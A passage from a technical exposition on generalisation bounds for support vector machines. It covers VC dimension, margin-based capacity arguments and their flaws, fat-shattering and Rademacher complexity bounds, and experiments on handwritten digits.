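A few stray points can make the hard margin very narrow. Suppose the widest margin without errors is 0.05, but accepting errors on 200 of the 10,000 points allows a margin of 0.1. Vapnik's version of the bound for hyperplanes with a margin counts a point as an error if it lies inside the margin or on the wrong side. The training error rises from zero to 0.02, the capacity term falls from 0.444 to 0.253, and the bound falls from 0.444 to 0.273. Widening the margin to 0.1 would lower the bound even if 1,900 points counted as errors.

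The soft-margin problem makes an exchange of this kind when it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

In the soft-margin objective, ½‖w‖² stands in for capacity and the total slack Σξᵢ for training error. Let w* be the solution for some value of C. If another hyperplane had less total slack and a weight vector no longer than w*, its objective would be lower and w* would not be the solution. So w* has the least total slack of all hyperplanes with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖w*‖. Solving the problem for one value of C is therefore one step of structural risk minimisation, the search within one of the nested classes. A larger C allows a longer w and so a larger class. If the data are separable, a large enough C gives the hard-margin solution.

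The total slack is only a substitute for the number of errors. A point far on the wrong side counts as one error but can have a slack of 5. Vapnik first writes the penalty as Σξᵢ^σ, which approaches the number of points with nonzero slack as σ approaches zero. He settles on σ = 1, the smallest exponent that keeps the computation simple. A soft-margin machine therefore does not minimise the VC bound itself. To choose C, the user still has to train with several values and compare the results by their bounds or by their errors on held-out data.

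### The argument in steps

For the hard margin, the case for the low-capacity strategy runs as follows.

1. Take a class of classifiers with VC dimension h that somebody fixed before seeing the training data. With probability at least 1 − η, every member of the class has a true error no higher than its training error plus the capacity term.
2. The capacity term rises with h.
3. For points in a ball of radius R, hyperplanes with a margin of at least γ have h ≤ min(⌈R²/γ²⌉, d) + 1.
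4. Of all hyperplanes with zero training error, the support vector machine has the largest γ.
5. The hyperplanes with at least this margin form a class to which premise 1 applies. (This premise needs the class to be fixed in advance.)
6. Therefore no other hyperplane with zero training error has a lower VC bound, when premise 3 supplies the value of h.

Premises 1 to 3 are theorems or follow easily from a formula, and premise 4 defines the machine. Premise 5 is the doubtful one because γ is known only after training. Burges called the original argument flawed for this reason as early as 1998.

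Even if all five premises held, the conclusion would concern only the bound. Researchers at Bell Labs used handwritten digits to test whether classifiers with lower bounds also make fewer errors.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Guyon and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 600 images and tested them on another 600, minimising squared error with a penalty on ‖w‖². The work predates kernel machines but used nested classes of the same form, ‖w‖² ≤ c. As the penalty increased, the bound and the test error both fell and then rose, reaching their minima at the same penalty. That penalty halved the test error, from 12.7 to 6.3 per cent, and cut the estimated capacity to a third of the number of weights. When they added products of pixels as features, the number of weights grew to 66,049, but the estimated capacity at the best setting was only 196.

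Vapnik's book reports a test of support vector machines on the postal digits, with 2,000 further images for testing. Each of the ten tasks was to tell one digit from the other nine. For every task, the experimenters trained polynomial machines of degree two to seven, estimated the VC dimension h as R²‖w‖², and selected the degree with the lowest estimate. The machines of degree three and above made no training errors, so choosing among them by estimated h applied the low-capacity strategy directly.

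| Digit | Degree selected | Estimate of h | Test errors at that degree | Fewest test errors at any degree from 2 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 530 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 7 | 101 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 842 | 28 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,157 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 4 | 962 | 30 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,090 | 22 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 626 | 15 | 12 |
| 7 | 5 | 530 | 11 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 1,445 | 24 | 24 |
| 9 | 5 | 1,226 | 11 | 11 |

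The selected degree was the best, or tied for best, on five digits, and led to one to three extra errors on the others. Vapnik takes this as evidence that the theory can find nearly the best degree. But the selected machines made 184 errors in all, the same total as using degree four for every digit would have given. Degree two would have given 216 and degree seven 225, so selecting the degree by the estimates of h avoided the worst choices without using any test data.

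The estimates are much less useful for comparing tasks. Digit 9 has the second-highest estimate of h but only 11 test errors, while digit 4 has a lower estimate and 30 errors. The estimates also give poor guarantees. With 7,300 examples, they correspond to bounds on the error rate between 29 per cent for digit 1 and 81 per cent for digit 8, when the true rates were around one per cent.

Burges applied the same idea to the width σ of a Gaussian kernel, on a larger set of digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He trained on 10,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels and tested on 60,000. Training determines the other parameters with this kernel, so he had only σ to choose. For each value of σ, he computed the diameter D of the smallest ball around the data in the feature space and the full width M of the gap. He then put the resulting limit on h into the VC bound and looked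 for the σ that gave the lowest bound. Since D²/M² = R²/γ² and the bound rises with h, this amounts to minimising D²/M².

The results by digit were:

- For the digit that Burges plotted, which he does not name, the bound and the test error had their minima in the same place.
- For each of the digits 2 to 9, the value of σ² with the lowest bound was within a factor of two of the value with the lowest test error. It was always too small, so the bound consistently pointed to kernels that were slightly too narrow.
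- For the digit 1, the result was inconclusive.

The VC bound was about 100 times the test error. In Burges's plot it stays above 0.35, so it is useless as a guarantee, because a classifier that rejected every image would be wrong only about a tenth of the time. Its minimum still gave a good kernel width σ from the training data alone. A tighter bound based on the number of support vectors had no minimum in the range Burges tested, so it did not help in choosing σ.

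This supports using R/γ to rank kernels. But every point on Burges's curve is the maximum-margin hyperplane of a different feature space, so the experiment did not compare wide margins with narrow ones in the same space. Digits are also a favourable case because few of their labels are ambiguous. Steinwart, in *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?*, showed that with noisy labels many of the known margin bounds cannot predict the error well, however large the sample.

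*Learning a hyperplane classifier by minimizing an exact bound on the VC dimension* (Jayadeva, 2014) takes the low-capacity strategy more literally than support vector machines do. Its "Minimal Complexity Machine" replaces R with the distance from the hyperplane to the farthest training point, and minimises the ratio of this distance to the margin. On 25 small datasets it matched or beat support vector machines in accuracy, and with a Gaussian kernel it often needed less than a tenth as many support vectors. The comparison is weak evidence for Jayadeva's explanation, a lower VC dimension, because many of the gains are smaller than the variation between test folds, and the paper describes a search for good settings only for the new machine. The method also has a theoretical difficulty, because its ratio ignores the data's spread parallel to the chosen hyperplane. The margin theorem depends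 on the spread in every direction, since hyperplanes that shatter a set of points have to face many different ways.

### Low bounds and low errors

Burges calls the VC bound a guide, since a smaller bound does not imply a smaller error. His "cautionary tale" is the nearest-neighbour rule, which can work well despite its infinite VC dimension. The VC bound does not hold for such a rule, because its proof requires training error to converge to true error uniformly over the class, and this convergence fails when the VC dimension is infinite.

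Burges also tried to violate the bound by building a classifier with a low bound and a high true error. His "notebook classifier" stores the labels of m of the n training examples and gives the same answer for everything else. If the two classes are equally common, its true error is ½. Its training error is lower by m/2n on average, because it gets the m stored examples right. Its VC dimension is m, and the capacity term for h = m always exceeds m/2n, so the bound still holds. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, for example, the gap between true and training error is 0.005, and the capacity term is 0.25.

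The nearest-neighbour rule and a notebook with room for all n examples both store the training set, so neither makes training errors, and the VC bound gives no useful limit on the error of either. On new cases, the notebook does no better than a coin toss, while the nearest-neighbour rule can do very well if similar objects tend to have the same label. The VC bound does not reflect this difference because it has to hold for every possible distribution of the data, including those in which similar objects are no more likely to share a label.

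On the postal digits, the best support vector machine in Vapnik's book had a test error of 4.0 per cent. Patrice Simard, Yann LeCun and John Denker reached 2.7 per cent, close to the human error rate of 2.5 per cent, with what is in effect a nearest-neighbour method that matched each new image against 7,200 stored templates. Their distance measure ignored small shifts, rotations and distortions, so it included knowledge about handwriting that neither the VC dimension h nor the margin measures.

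## Whether a margin found in the data can lower the VC dimension

The argument that support vector machines have low capacity treats the class of hyperplanes with at least the margin found in training as if it had been fixed before the data were seen. If that is a mistake, the VC bound applies only to the whole class from which training could have chosen, which is usually enormous for kernel machines.

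### The whole class of a kernel machine

Burges proves that support vector machines with a given kernel have a VC dimension of p + 1, where p is the dimension of the feature space, provided that the penalty C can be set as high as necessary. The proof takes one of m points as the origin. Hyperplanes can then shatter the m points exactly when the position vectors of the other m − 1 are linearly independent. A p-dimensional space contains at most p linearly independent vectors, so hyperplanes can shatter p + 1 points but no more. With a large enough C, training finds a separating hyperplane for every labelling of those points, so the machines can shatter them too.

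The formula sometimes gives a value that is one too high. In the plane, the kernel x·z + 1 has a three-dimensional feature space with coordinates x₁, x₂ and 1. Its classifiers are straight lines, so their VC dimension is 3, but the formula gives 4. The difference hardly matters for a space of 183 million dimensions.

Burges's proof for the Gaussian kernel uses points that lie far apart compared with the kernel width σ. Their images in the feature space are almost perpendicular and therefore linearly independent. Since there can be any number of such points, the VC dimension is infinite.

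Burges also gives the machine that produces each labelling. Suppose n₊ of the n points have label +1 and n₋ have label −1. The solution gives each positive point the weight λ = 2n₋/n and each negative point λ = 2n₊/n, with b = (n₊ − n₋)/n. Because the points hardly affect one another, the output at each point is close to λᵢyᵢ + b. With three positive points and one negative, the weights are ½ and 3/2, and b is ½. The output is ½ + ½ = 1 at the positive points and −3/2 + ½ = −1 at the negative one, so the machine labels all four correctly and they lie on the edges of the gap.

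With a Gaussian kernel, any set of distinct points is linearly independent in the feature space, however close together the points are and whatever the value of σ. The VC dimension therefore stays infinite for every fixed σ even when the data lie in a bounded region, contrary to Burges's suggestion that restricting σ is a good way to control it there. As the points get closer together, the margin with which hyperplanes can separate them shrinks.

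Applied to the whole class, then, the VC bound guarantees nothing for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. In *Lecture 10* of an Oxford course on learning theory, Worrell calls bounds based on VC dimension "too general to provide guarantees in this case". Any guarantee has to use the margin found in training, and there are two objections to doing that with the VC bound.

### A class chosen after the data

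The VC bound holds however much one searches within a class, but the class must be chosen independently of the sample. Suppose the notebook classifier has stored all 10,000 training examples and is then declared the only member of its class. This class cannot shatter even one point, so its VC dimension is zero. The training error is also zero, and the formula with h = 0 gives a bound of about 0.02. But if the two labels are equally common and new points never repeat old ones, the true error is ½. The correct class contains every notebook classifier that a sample of this size could have produced, and its VC dimension is 10,000.

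The class of "hyperplanes with a margin of at least 0.1 on the training points" is a milder case of the same problem. A hyperplane can belong to this class for one sample and not for another, because a single training point within 0.1 of it excludes it. Mount stresses that the proof has to cover every hyperplane that could have been considered in training, including on a fresh draw of the training data. Fixing the margin at 0.1 in advance does not help, because which hyperplanes qualify still depends on the sample.

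Vapnik's ordering by R²‖w‖² has the same problem, even though the length of w is the only property of the hyperplane it uses. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the classifier sign(w·x + b) unchanged, so every hyperplane has a version with ‖w‖ as small as you like. A limit on ‖w‖ therefore excludes hyperplanes only after the user has fixed the scale so that the nearest training point has y(w·x + b) = 1, which requires the training points. Burges cites Vapnik's 1995 book on this flaw.

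### New points inside the gap

Burges adds a second objection. Hard-margin training leaves no training points inside the gap, but new points may fall there, and the margin theorem covers only points outside it. A support vector machine labels a new point in the gap according to which side of the hyperplane it is on. Under that rule, the set of classifiers is the set of all hyperplanes, which has a VC dimension of d + 1.

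Giving every point in the gap the label −1 does not lower the VC dimension. The region with label +1 is then everything beyond one edge of the gap. That edge can pass as close to the points as you like, because the points just behind it lie in the gap and get the label −1 anyway. These classifiers can therefore shatter any set that hyperplanes without a margin can shatter, however wide the gap is. Burges credits John Shawe-Taylor with noticing that a fixed label in the gap raises the VC dimension.

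The other obvious rule is to count every point in the gap as an error. Shattering then needs a new definition, because a classifier can be wrong about a point without giving it the opposite label. In Burges's definition, a class shatters a set of points if, for every choice of true labels, some classifier in the class is wrong about every point. This agrees with the usual definition for classifiers that label every point. But under this rule, a classifier whose gap contains the whole ball is wrong about every point in the ball, whatever the true labels. A class that includes such a classifier therefore shatters sets of every size, and Burges calls the resulting bound useless.

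### Gap-tolerant classifiers

Burges's own solution is the "gap-tolerant classifier", which consists of a ball of diameter D and two parallel hyperplanes a distance M apart. It labels each point that is inside the ball and outside the gap between the hyperplanes, according to which side of the gap the point is on. All other points get no label and count as correct by definition. Training may use only classifiers that label every training example, though some of the labels may be wrong.

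Each classifier has its own ball and gap, so the class of those with D at most 2 and M at least 0.2, for example, is the same for every sample. To be wrong about all the points in a set, a gap-tolerant classifier has to label all of them, so they must all lie outside its gap. The margin theorem then applies exactly, and h is at most min(⌈D²/M²⌉, d) + 1. Burges describes how to carry out structural risk minimisation with these classes. His procedure starts with the classifiers in the class that make the fewest training errors, takes the one with the widest margin and records its risk bound. It then repeats this step, allowing one more error each time, and keeps the classifier with the lowest bound.

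The proof that the VC bound holds for gap-tolerant classifiers is incomplete. It counts the different subsets of the training sample and its imaginary second sample that classifiers can get wrong. Suppose that all the true labels are +1. A gap-tolerant classifier is then wrong about the points beyond the negative edge of its gap. This edge can pass between points that are very close together, because those on its other side fall in the gap and count as correct. The number of subsets is therefore at least as large as for hyperplanes without a margin, and the margin theorem does not limit it. Burges's definition of shattering does not account for this because it requires only that a classifier can be wrong about every point at once.

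Even a complete proof would not cover support vector machines. It would bound only the chance that a new point lies outside the gap, inside the ball and on the wrong side. The true error of a support vector machine also includes its mistakes on points in the gap or outside the ball. Training selects a gap because it contains no training points, so the lack of training points there is poor evidence that new points will avoid it. Burges thinks it "very reasonable" to expect that support vector machines gain a similar kind of capacity control, but he says that his argument does not demonstrate it.

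Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran introduced partial concept classes, in which each classifier labels a point +1 or −1 or leaves it undefined. A partial class shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them with +1 and −1. As *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem* (2026) recounts, they proved that such a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, just as for ordinary classes. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) names half-spaces with a large margin as one of the most prominent examples. In this framework, a margin of γ literally gives a low VC dimension. This result assumes that some hyperplane with margin γ correctly classifies both the training points and new points, with none of them in its gap. The learnability theorem also guarantees only that some learning method succeeds, which need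 not be the support vector machine.

Filling in the undefined labels is called "disambiguation", and the rule for doing so can vary from point to point. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) reports that Alon and his co-authors constructed a partial class that is easy to learn but that no ordinary class of bounded VC dimension can represent. In *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025), Blondal, Hatami and colleagues proved a related result, that every disambiguation of large-margin half-spaces in infinitely many dimensions has unbounded Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an opponent can force on a learner who sees the examples one at a time. This does not rule out a disambiguation with finite VC dimension, since classifiers that split a line at a single threshold have infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension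 of only 1.

### Vapnik's working sample

Vapnik dealt with both objections differently in his 1998 book *Statistical Learning Theory*. As Mount explains, its proof of the margin theorem (Theorem 8.4) assumes that the positions of all future points are known along with the training examples. Vapnik calls the future points the "working sample" and the two sets together the "complete sample".

Each way a hyperplane can divide the complete sample has a margin that depends only on the positions of the points. The divisions with a margin of at least γ therefore form a class that does not depend on the labels or on which points are the training examples. No future point can fall within the margin either, because the margin is now the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point of the complete sample.

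In most applications, however, nobody has the future points during training. Theorem 10.3, later in the same book, gives the result without a working sample, and most applications seem to rely on this version. Vapnik presents it as a consequence of Theorem 8.4. Mount argues that the book never establishes this, because nothing in Theorem 10.3 supplies the working sample that Theorem 8.4 requires. He leaves open whether some version of Theorem 10.3 does follow.

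Training becomes harder if a reader tries to rescue the theorem by taking the working sample literally and supplying the future points along with the training examples. Suppose the training examples lie on a line, with one labelled −1 at the point −1 and one labelled +1 at the point +1. The boundary with the widest margin is at 0, and its margin is 1. If the working sample has a point at 0, the best boundaries are instead at −½ and +½, each with a margin of ½, so R²/γ² rises from 1 to 4. Because the solutions between these two equally good ones are worse, the problem is no longer convex and the usual algorithms do not apply. Mount adds that the user would in principle have to retrain the machine for every new case, and that the common software libraries do not accept unlabelled points for training anyway.

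Alternatively, the working sample could exist only in the proof. Training may then return a different hyperplane from the one the theorem covers. In the example, training returns the boundary at 0, which has no margin on the complete sample. The user cannot put the training margin into the bound, because the theorem requires the margin on the complete sample, which may be much narrower. Mount objects to authors who treat the working sample as real in one step of the argument and imaginary in the next.

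### Fat-shattering dimension

Mount's preferred fix is to replace VC dimension with a quantity that depends on the margin. John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony did this in *Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies* (1998), using the fat-shattering dimension. *Comparative Learning* (2022) traces that dimension to Kearns and Schapire in 1994.

The definition applies to a class F of functions f that give each point a real number, from which a classifier takes the sign. The class F fat-shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ at scale γ if there are numbers r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every labelling y₁, …, yₘ, some function f in F satisfies

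yᵢ(f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) ≥ γ for every i

The fat-shattering dimension of F at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the size of the largest set that F fat-shatters at that scale, or infinite if there is no largest. Each rᵢ is a reference level for one point. The function's value at that point must be at least γ above the level when the label is +1 and at least γ below it when the label is −1. The levels may differ between points but must be the same for all 2ᵐ labellings.

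For a linear machine without an offset, let F consist of the functions f(x) = u·x with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, on points within distance R of the origin. When u has length 1, f(x) is the signed distance from x to the hyperplane. If every level is zero, fat-shattering at scale γ is the same as shattering with margin γ, the notion in Vapnik's theorem. Other levels do not let F shatter more points than the margin allows, for the same reason that an offset shared by all labellings would not. The coin-tossing proof then gives, as before,

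fat(γ) ≤ R²/γ²

According to Hush and Scovel, Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor used Gurvits's idea in 1999 to bound a version of the dimension in which all the points share one level. Allowing an offset b raises the limit by only a constant factor. Adding a coordinate R to each point and a coordinate b/R to the weight vector turns a hyperplane with an offset into one through the origin in a space with one more dimension, because the product of the added coordinates is b. If |b| is at most R, the maximum lengths of the points and of the weight vectors each grow by a factor of √2, and the limit becomes 4R²/γ².

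The class F is the same for every sample and every γ, and it contains every hyperplane through the origin. In a million dimensions, the VC dimension of its classifiers is a million, but its fat-shattering dimension reaches a million only once the scale is as small as R/1,000.

The finite limit at every scale is a property of spaces with an inner product. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) studies a generalisation of half-spaces to arbitrary metric spaces, where only distances between points are available. If the margin is large enough, the classifiers are learnable in every such space, and the proof needs only the triangle inequality. For smaller margins, they are learnable in some spaces but not in others.

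### From fat-shattering to true error

The proof of a margin bound resembles that of the VC bound, but it counts functions only approximately. MLweb's *Margin-based error bound* describes the change as replacing the number of labellings with a covering number. The argument below assumes a margin γ chosen in advance.

1. Imagine a second sample of n points. Suppose that some f in F has yf(x) ≥ γ at every training point but a true error above ε. Unless n is very small, f will probably be wrong about at least εn/2 points of the second sample, which means that yf(x) ≤ 0 there.
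2. Make a list of N functions such that every f in F lies within less than γ/2 of some function g on the list, at all 2n points. The smallest N for which this is possible is the covering number.
3. Replace f by its neighbour g. At the training points, yg(x) is above γ/2. At the points that f gets wrong, yg(x) is below γ/2. So g also separates the training points from the mistakes.
4. Pair each training point with one from the second sample and swap the two whenever a coin lands heads. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping changes no probabilities. For a single g, the chance that εn/2 or more points have yg(x) below γ/2 and all of them end up in the second sample is at most 2^(−εn/2).
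5. Add up this chance over the N functions, and double it to allow for the "probably" in the first step. Setting the result equal to η gives ε = (2/n)(log₂N + log₂(2/η)).

With probability at least 1 − η, every f in F with a margin of at least γ on the training points therefore has a true error of at most this ε. The logarithm of N depends mainly on the fat-shattering dimension at a fixed fraction of γ, multiplied by logarithmic factors in n. It does not depend on the number of dimensions of the space.

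This proof covers new points inside the gap. The machine labels them by the sign of f, as a real support vector machine does, and they count as errors only if the sign is wrong. The proof can replace f by g because training points have to clear the boundary by γ, while a point becomes an error only when yf(x) is zero or less. These conditions differ by γ, which allows an approximation error of γ/2 on each side. The ordinary VC proof has no such tolerance, so it has to count labellings exactly.

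### A bound for whatever margin training finds

The argument so far requires us to choose γ before training, but we learn the margin only afterwards. Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors solve this by proving the bound for many margins at once and dividing the permitted probability of failure among them.

Before seeing the data, the user chooses a grid of margins, such as R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on. The bound for the first margin is allowed to fail with probability η/2, the second with probability η/4, the third with η/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to η, so with probability at least 1 − η none of the bounds fails. After training the machine, the user can apply the bound for the largest margin on the grid that does not exceed the observed margin. For R = 1 and η = 0.05, the first three margins are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and their bounds are allowed to fail with probabilities 0.025, 0.0125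 and 0.00625.

| Margin found by training | Margin used in the bound | Limit on fat(γ) | Permitted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 4 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.0125 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 64 | 0.00625 |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 0.0625 | 256 | 0.003125 |

Rounding the margin down raises the limit. A margin of 0.24 has a limit of 17, but the user has to round it down to 0.125, for which the limit is 64. A finer grid reduces this increase. With margins of R/√k for every k from 1 to 10,000, the limit at each step is k, and a margin of 0.24 gives 18. Each of the 10,000 bounds then gets a ten-thousandth of η. Since η enters the bound through a logarithm, this adds (2/n)·log₂10,000 to it, or less than 0.003 when n is 10,000.

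Structural risk minimisation uses the same device when it divides η among K classes. One can list margin values before seeing the sample, but Vapnik's classes of hyperplanes depend on the sample, so the device could not repair his original argument.

The radius R needs similar care, since new points may fall outside the ball around the training data. With a Gaussian kernel, the user can safely set R = 1 before seeing any data. For images of 256 pixels with values between −1 and 1, R = 16 is always large enough in the original space. Where no such limit exists, the user can set up a second grid for R.

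Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors call a wide margin a form of "luckiness". Nothing guarantees one in advance, and Worrell likewise limits the benefit of margin bounds to "favourable situations" in which training finds a wide margin. The VC dimension of a Gaussian machine is infinite whatever margin training finds, so it is the same whether the machine found a real pattern or merely stored the examples with a very narrow kernel. The limit on fat(γ), by contrast, is far lower for a wide margin than for the tiny one that such a kernel produces.

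This approach gives a looser bound. If the covering argument needs fat-shattering at an eighth of the margin, for example, R²/γ² becomes 64R²/γ². In 1998 Burges described the data-dependent bounds as "much looser" than the VC bounds, and concluded that structural risk minimisation did not yet rigorously explain why support vector machines work. John Langford and Shawe-Taylor later improved on the 1998 result in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*. They report removing a factor of the squared logarithm of the sample size, and give constants of 9 or 18 where the earlier papers had 1,000 or stated none.

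### Data-dependent classes in general

As an alternative to fat-shattering, Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002), in *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*, extend VC theory directly to classes that depend on the sample. They design a classifier in two steps, first using the data to restrict the class and then minimising training error within the restricted class. They define a measure of complexity for these classes, prove error bounds in terms of it, and show that structural risk minimisation over data-dependent hierarchies is consistent, meaning that its error approaches the best possible as the sample grows.

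A simple class shows why this can work. It contains only the hyperplanes that lie halfway between two training points, at right angles to the line joining them, so it depends entirely on the sample. But 20,000 points, enough for a training sample of 10,000 and an imaginary second one, contain only about 200 million pairs, and each pair gives two classifiers. All the possible training samples from these points therefore produce at most 400 million classifiers in total, in any number of dimensions, compared with 2^20,000 conceivable labellings. The bound has to cover all 400 million, and it can because it depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 20.

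Such a simple count does not work for hyperplanes with a wide margin on the training points. They may pass arbitrarily close to points of the second sample, and in a high-dimensional space they can divide those points in a huge number of ways. The proof for margins therefore uses an approximate count, the covering number.

### Which dimension the margin lowers

The class from which a support vector machine takes its hyperplane has the same VC dimension, often infinite, whatever margin training finds. The common claim that maximising the margin lowers the machine's VC dimension is therefore false if taken literally. A wider margin does allow the user to measure the class at a coarser scale, at which its fat-shattering dimension is lower. Vapnik's theorem is correct as a theorem about shattering with a margin, so it also concerns a scale-sensitive dimension, even though he called it VC dimension.

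Most of the low-capacity argument still holds with this change. The fixed class of all linear functions with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 replaces the hyperplanes selected by the sample, and a margin bound that holds over the whole grid replaces the VC bound. The support vector machine's hyperplane still has the widest margin of all those with zero training error, so none of the others has a lower margin bound. Effective capacity in this sense depends on both the class and the data, so nobody can know it before training.

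## How much error a measured margin guarantees

Margin bounds turn a margin found in training into a limit on true error. Apart from the permitted chance of failure η, they depend mostly on one number,

q = R²/(γ²n)

which compares R²/γ², the limit on the fat-shattering dimension, with the number of training examples. A margin of a tenth of the radius and 10,000 examples give q = 0.01. To keep the formulas short, take hyperplanes through the origin, each with a perpendicular vector u of length 1, and let R be the largest possible distance of a point from the origin.

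Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor published a bound of this kind in 1999. With probability at least 1 − η, it holds for every hyperplane and every γ such that all the training points are on the correct side at a distance of at least γ:

true error ≤ c(q ln²n + ln(e/η)/n)

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. Because the bound covers all margins at once, the user can insert the one that training found. But with 10,000 examples ln²n is about 85, so for q = 0.01 the first term is already 0.85 before multiplying by c.

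They also allowed some points to fall short. Let the margin error μ be the fraction of training points with y(u·x) ≤ γ, which includes points on the correct side that lie too close to the hyperplane. Then

true error ≤ μ + c√(q ln²n + ln(e/η)/n)

The square root makes the added term larger, since the quantity under it is below 1 whenever the bound is useful.

### Fitting random signs

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, removed the logarithm from this second bound by measuring capacity differently. Toss a fair coin for each training point to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that matches them best. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average score of the best match:

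average over the coin tosses of max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)

(Bartlett and Mendelson's own definition has an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value.) A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its agreement with random signs averages to zero. A class of classifiers that can produce every labelling of the points has complexity 1. Unlike VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the points drawn.

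For the linear functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, the calculation is short. The sum Σ σᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals w·(Σ σᵢxᵢ), and the best w has length B and points in the same direction as Σ σᵢxᵢ, so the maximum is B‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖. This is the random walk from the proof of the margin theorem, and its average squared length is Σ ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR². The complexity is therefore at most

(B/n) · R√n = BR/√n

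in any number of dimensions. A slightly sharper version keeps Σ ‖xᵢ‖² instead of nR², so a few distant points do little harm.

Worrell uses the ramp loss to bound the true error in terms of complexity. This loss is 1 when y(w·x) is zero or less, 0 when y(w·x) is 1 or more, and 1 − y(w·x) in between. The argument has four steps.

1. The ramp loss is 1 on every misclassified point, so the true error is at most the expected ramp loss on a new example.
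2. Consider the largest amount by which the expected ramp loss of any function in the class exceeds its average on the training set. Swapping examples with an imaginary second sample, as in the fat-shattering proof, turns this excess into a sum with random signs. On average it is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.
3. The ramp is never steeper than 1, and by a lemma of Talagrand such a function cannot raise the complexity. The labels make no difference, because a random sign multiplied by yᵢ is still a random sign. The losses therefore have complexity at most BR/√n. A direct count of errors jumps from 1 to 0, so the lemma would not apply to it.
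4. Changing one training example changes the largest excess by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, it is no more than √(ln(1/η)/2n) above its average.

So for any B chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − η, every w with ‖w‖ ≤ B satisfies

true error ≤ average ramp loss in training + 2BR/√n + √(ln(1/η)/2n)

At the usual scale, a hard-margin machine has y(w·x) ≥ 1 at every training point, so its training ramp loss is zero. Its weight vector has norm ‖w‖ = 1/γ, and setting B = 1/γ turns the middle term into 2√q. This argument does not use VC dimension.

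The length of w is known only after training, so the user again needs a grid of values. Worrell proves the bound simultaneously for B = 2, 4, 8 and so on, which at most doubles the middle term. A finer grid, with R²/γ² rounded up to a whole number no greater than 10,000, loosens the bound less. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, it raises the last term from 0.012 to 0.025. The next table compares the result with the VC bound when h is set to the margin theorem's limit.

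| Margin (R = 1) | Rademacher bound | VC bound with the margin theorem's h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | above 1 | 0.88 |

The VC figures are derived by treating the class as fixed in advance, which is invalid. The Rademacher figures have a complete proof and are nearly the same. They are for hyperplanes through the origin, and adding an offset can double the middle term, which would raise 0.22 to 0.42. Even so, the flaw in the usual VC argument did not make its figures much too optimistic.

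### Soft margins

The Rademacher bound also covers soft margins. A ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance γ charges at most 1 for each point that misses the margin, so

true error ≤ μ + 2√q + √(ln(1/η)/2n)

Suppose, as before, that accepting errors on 200 of 10,000 points widens the margin from 0.05 to 0.1. With the finer grid, the bound falls from 0.42 to 0.24.

The margin error μ treats a point just inside the gap like one far on the wrong side. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998), in *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, use the slack instead. Let ξᵢ be the distance by which the i-th point misses the margin γ, or zero if it does not miss it, and let s = √(Σ ξᵢ²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on true error is of order

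(R + s)²/(γ²n)

with no separate term for training errors.

The proof makes the data separable by adding dimensions. Each training point gets an extra coordinate of its own, which has the value Δ at that point and zero everywhere else. Adding yᵢξᵢ/Δ to u along this coordinate raises the point's value of y(u·x) by exactly ξᵢ, so every training point now reaches γ and the hard-margin bound applies. New examples have zeros in all the extra coordinates, so the machine classifies them as before. (The theorem excludes the case in which a new example may exactly repeat a misclassified training point.)

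However, this makes the vectors longer. The squared length of each point is now at most R² + Δ², and the squared length of u is 1 + s²/Δ². The product of these two expressions is smallest when Δ² = Rs, where it equals (R + s)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, a single point that lies 0.1 on the wrong side of the hyperplane has a slack of 0.2 and raises (R + s)²/γ² from 100 to 144. If 200 points lie exactly on the hyperplane, s is 1.41 and the ratio is 583. A few stray points loosen the bound only a little, but if a fixed fraction of the data falls short of the margin, s² grows in proportion to n and the bound stops improving with more examples.

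Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini show that minimising their bound gives the same set of solutions as the soft-margin machine with squared slacks. They also prove a bound for the plain sum Σ ξᵢ, which the common form of the machine penalises. Cortes and Vapnik had used slack as a substitute for counting errors, and these bounds give a reason to minimise the slack itself.

### Removing the excess logarithms

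When every training point meets the margin, the 1999 bound falls in proportion to q, and Bartlett and Mendelson's bound falls more slowly, in proportion to √q. With 10,000 examples and equal constants, however, the 1999 bound is larger unless the margin exceeds about 0.85R, because it includes a factor of ln²n.

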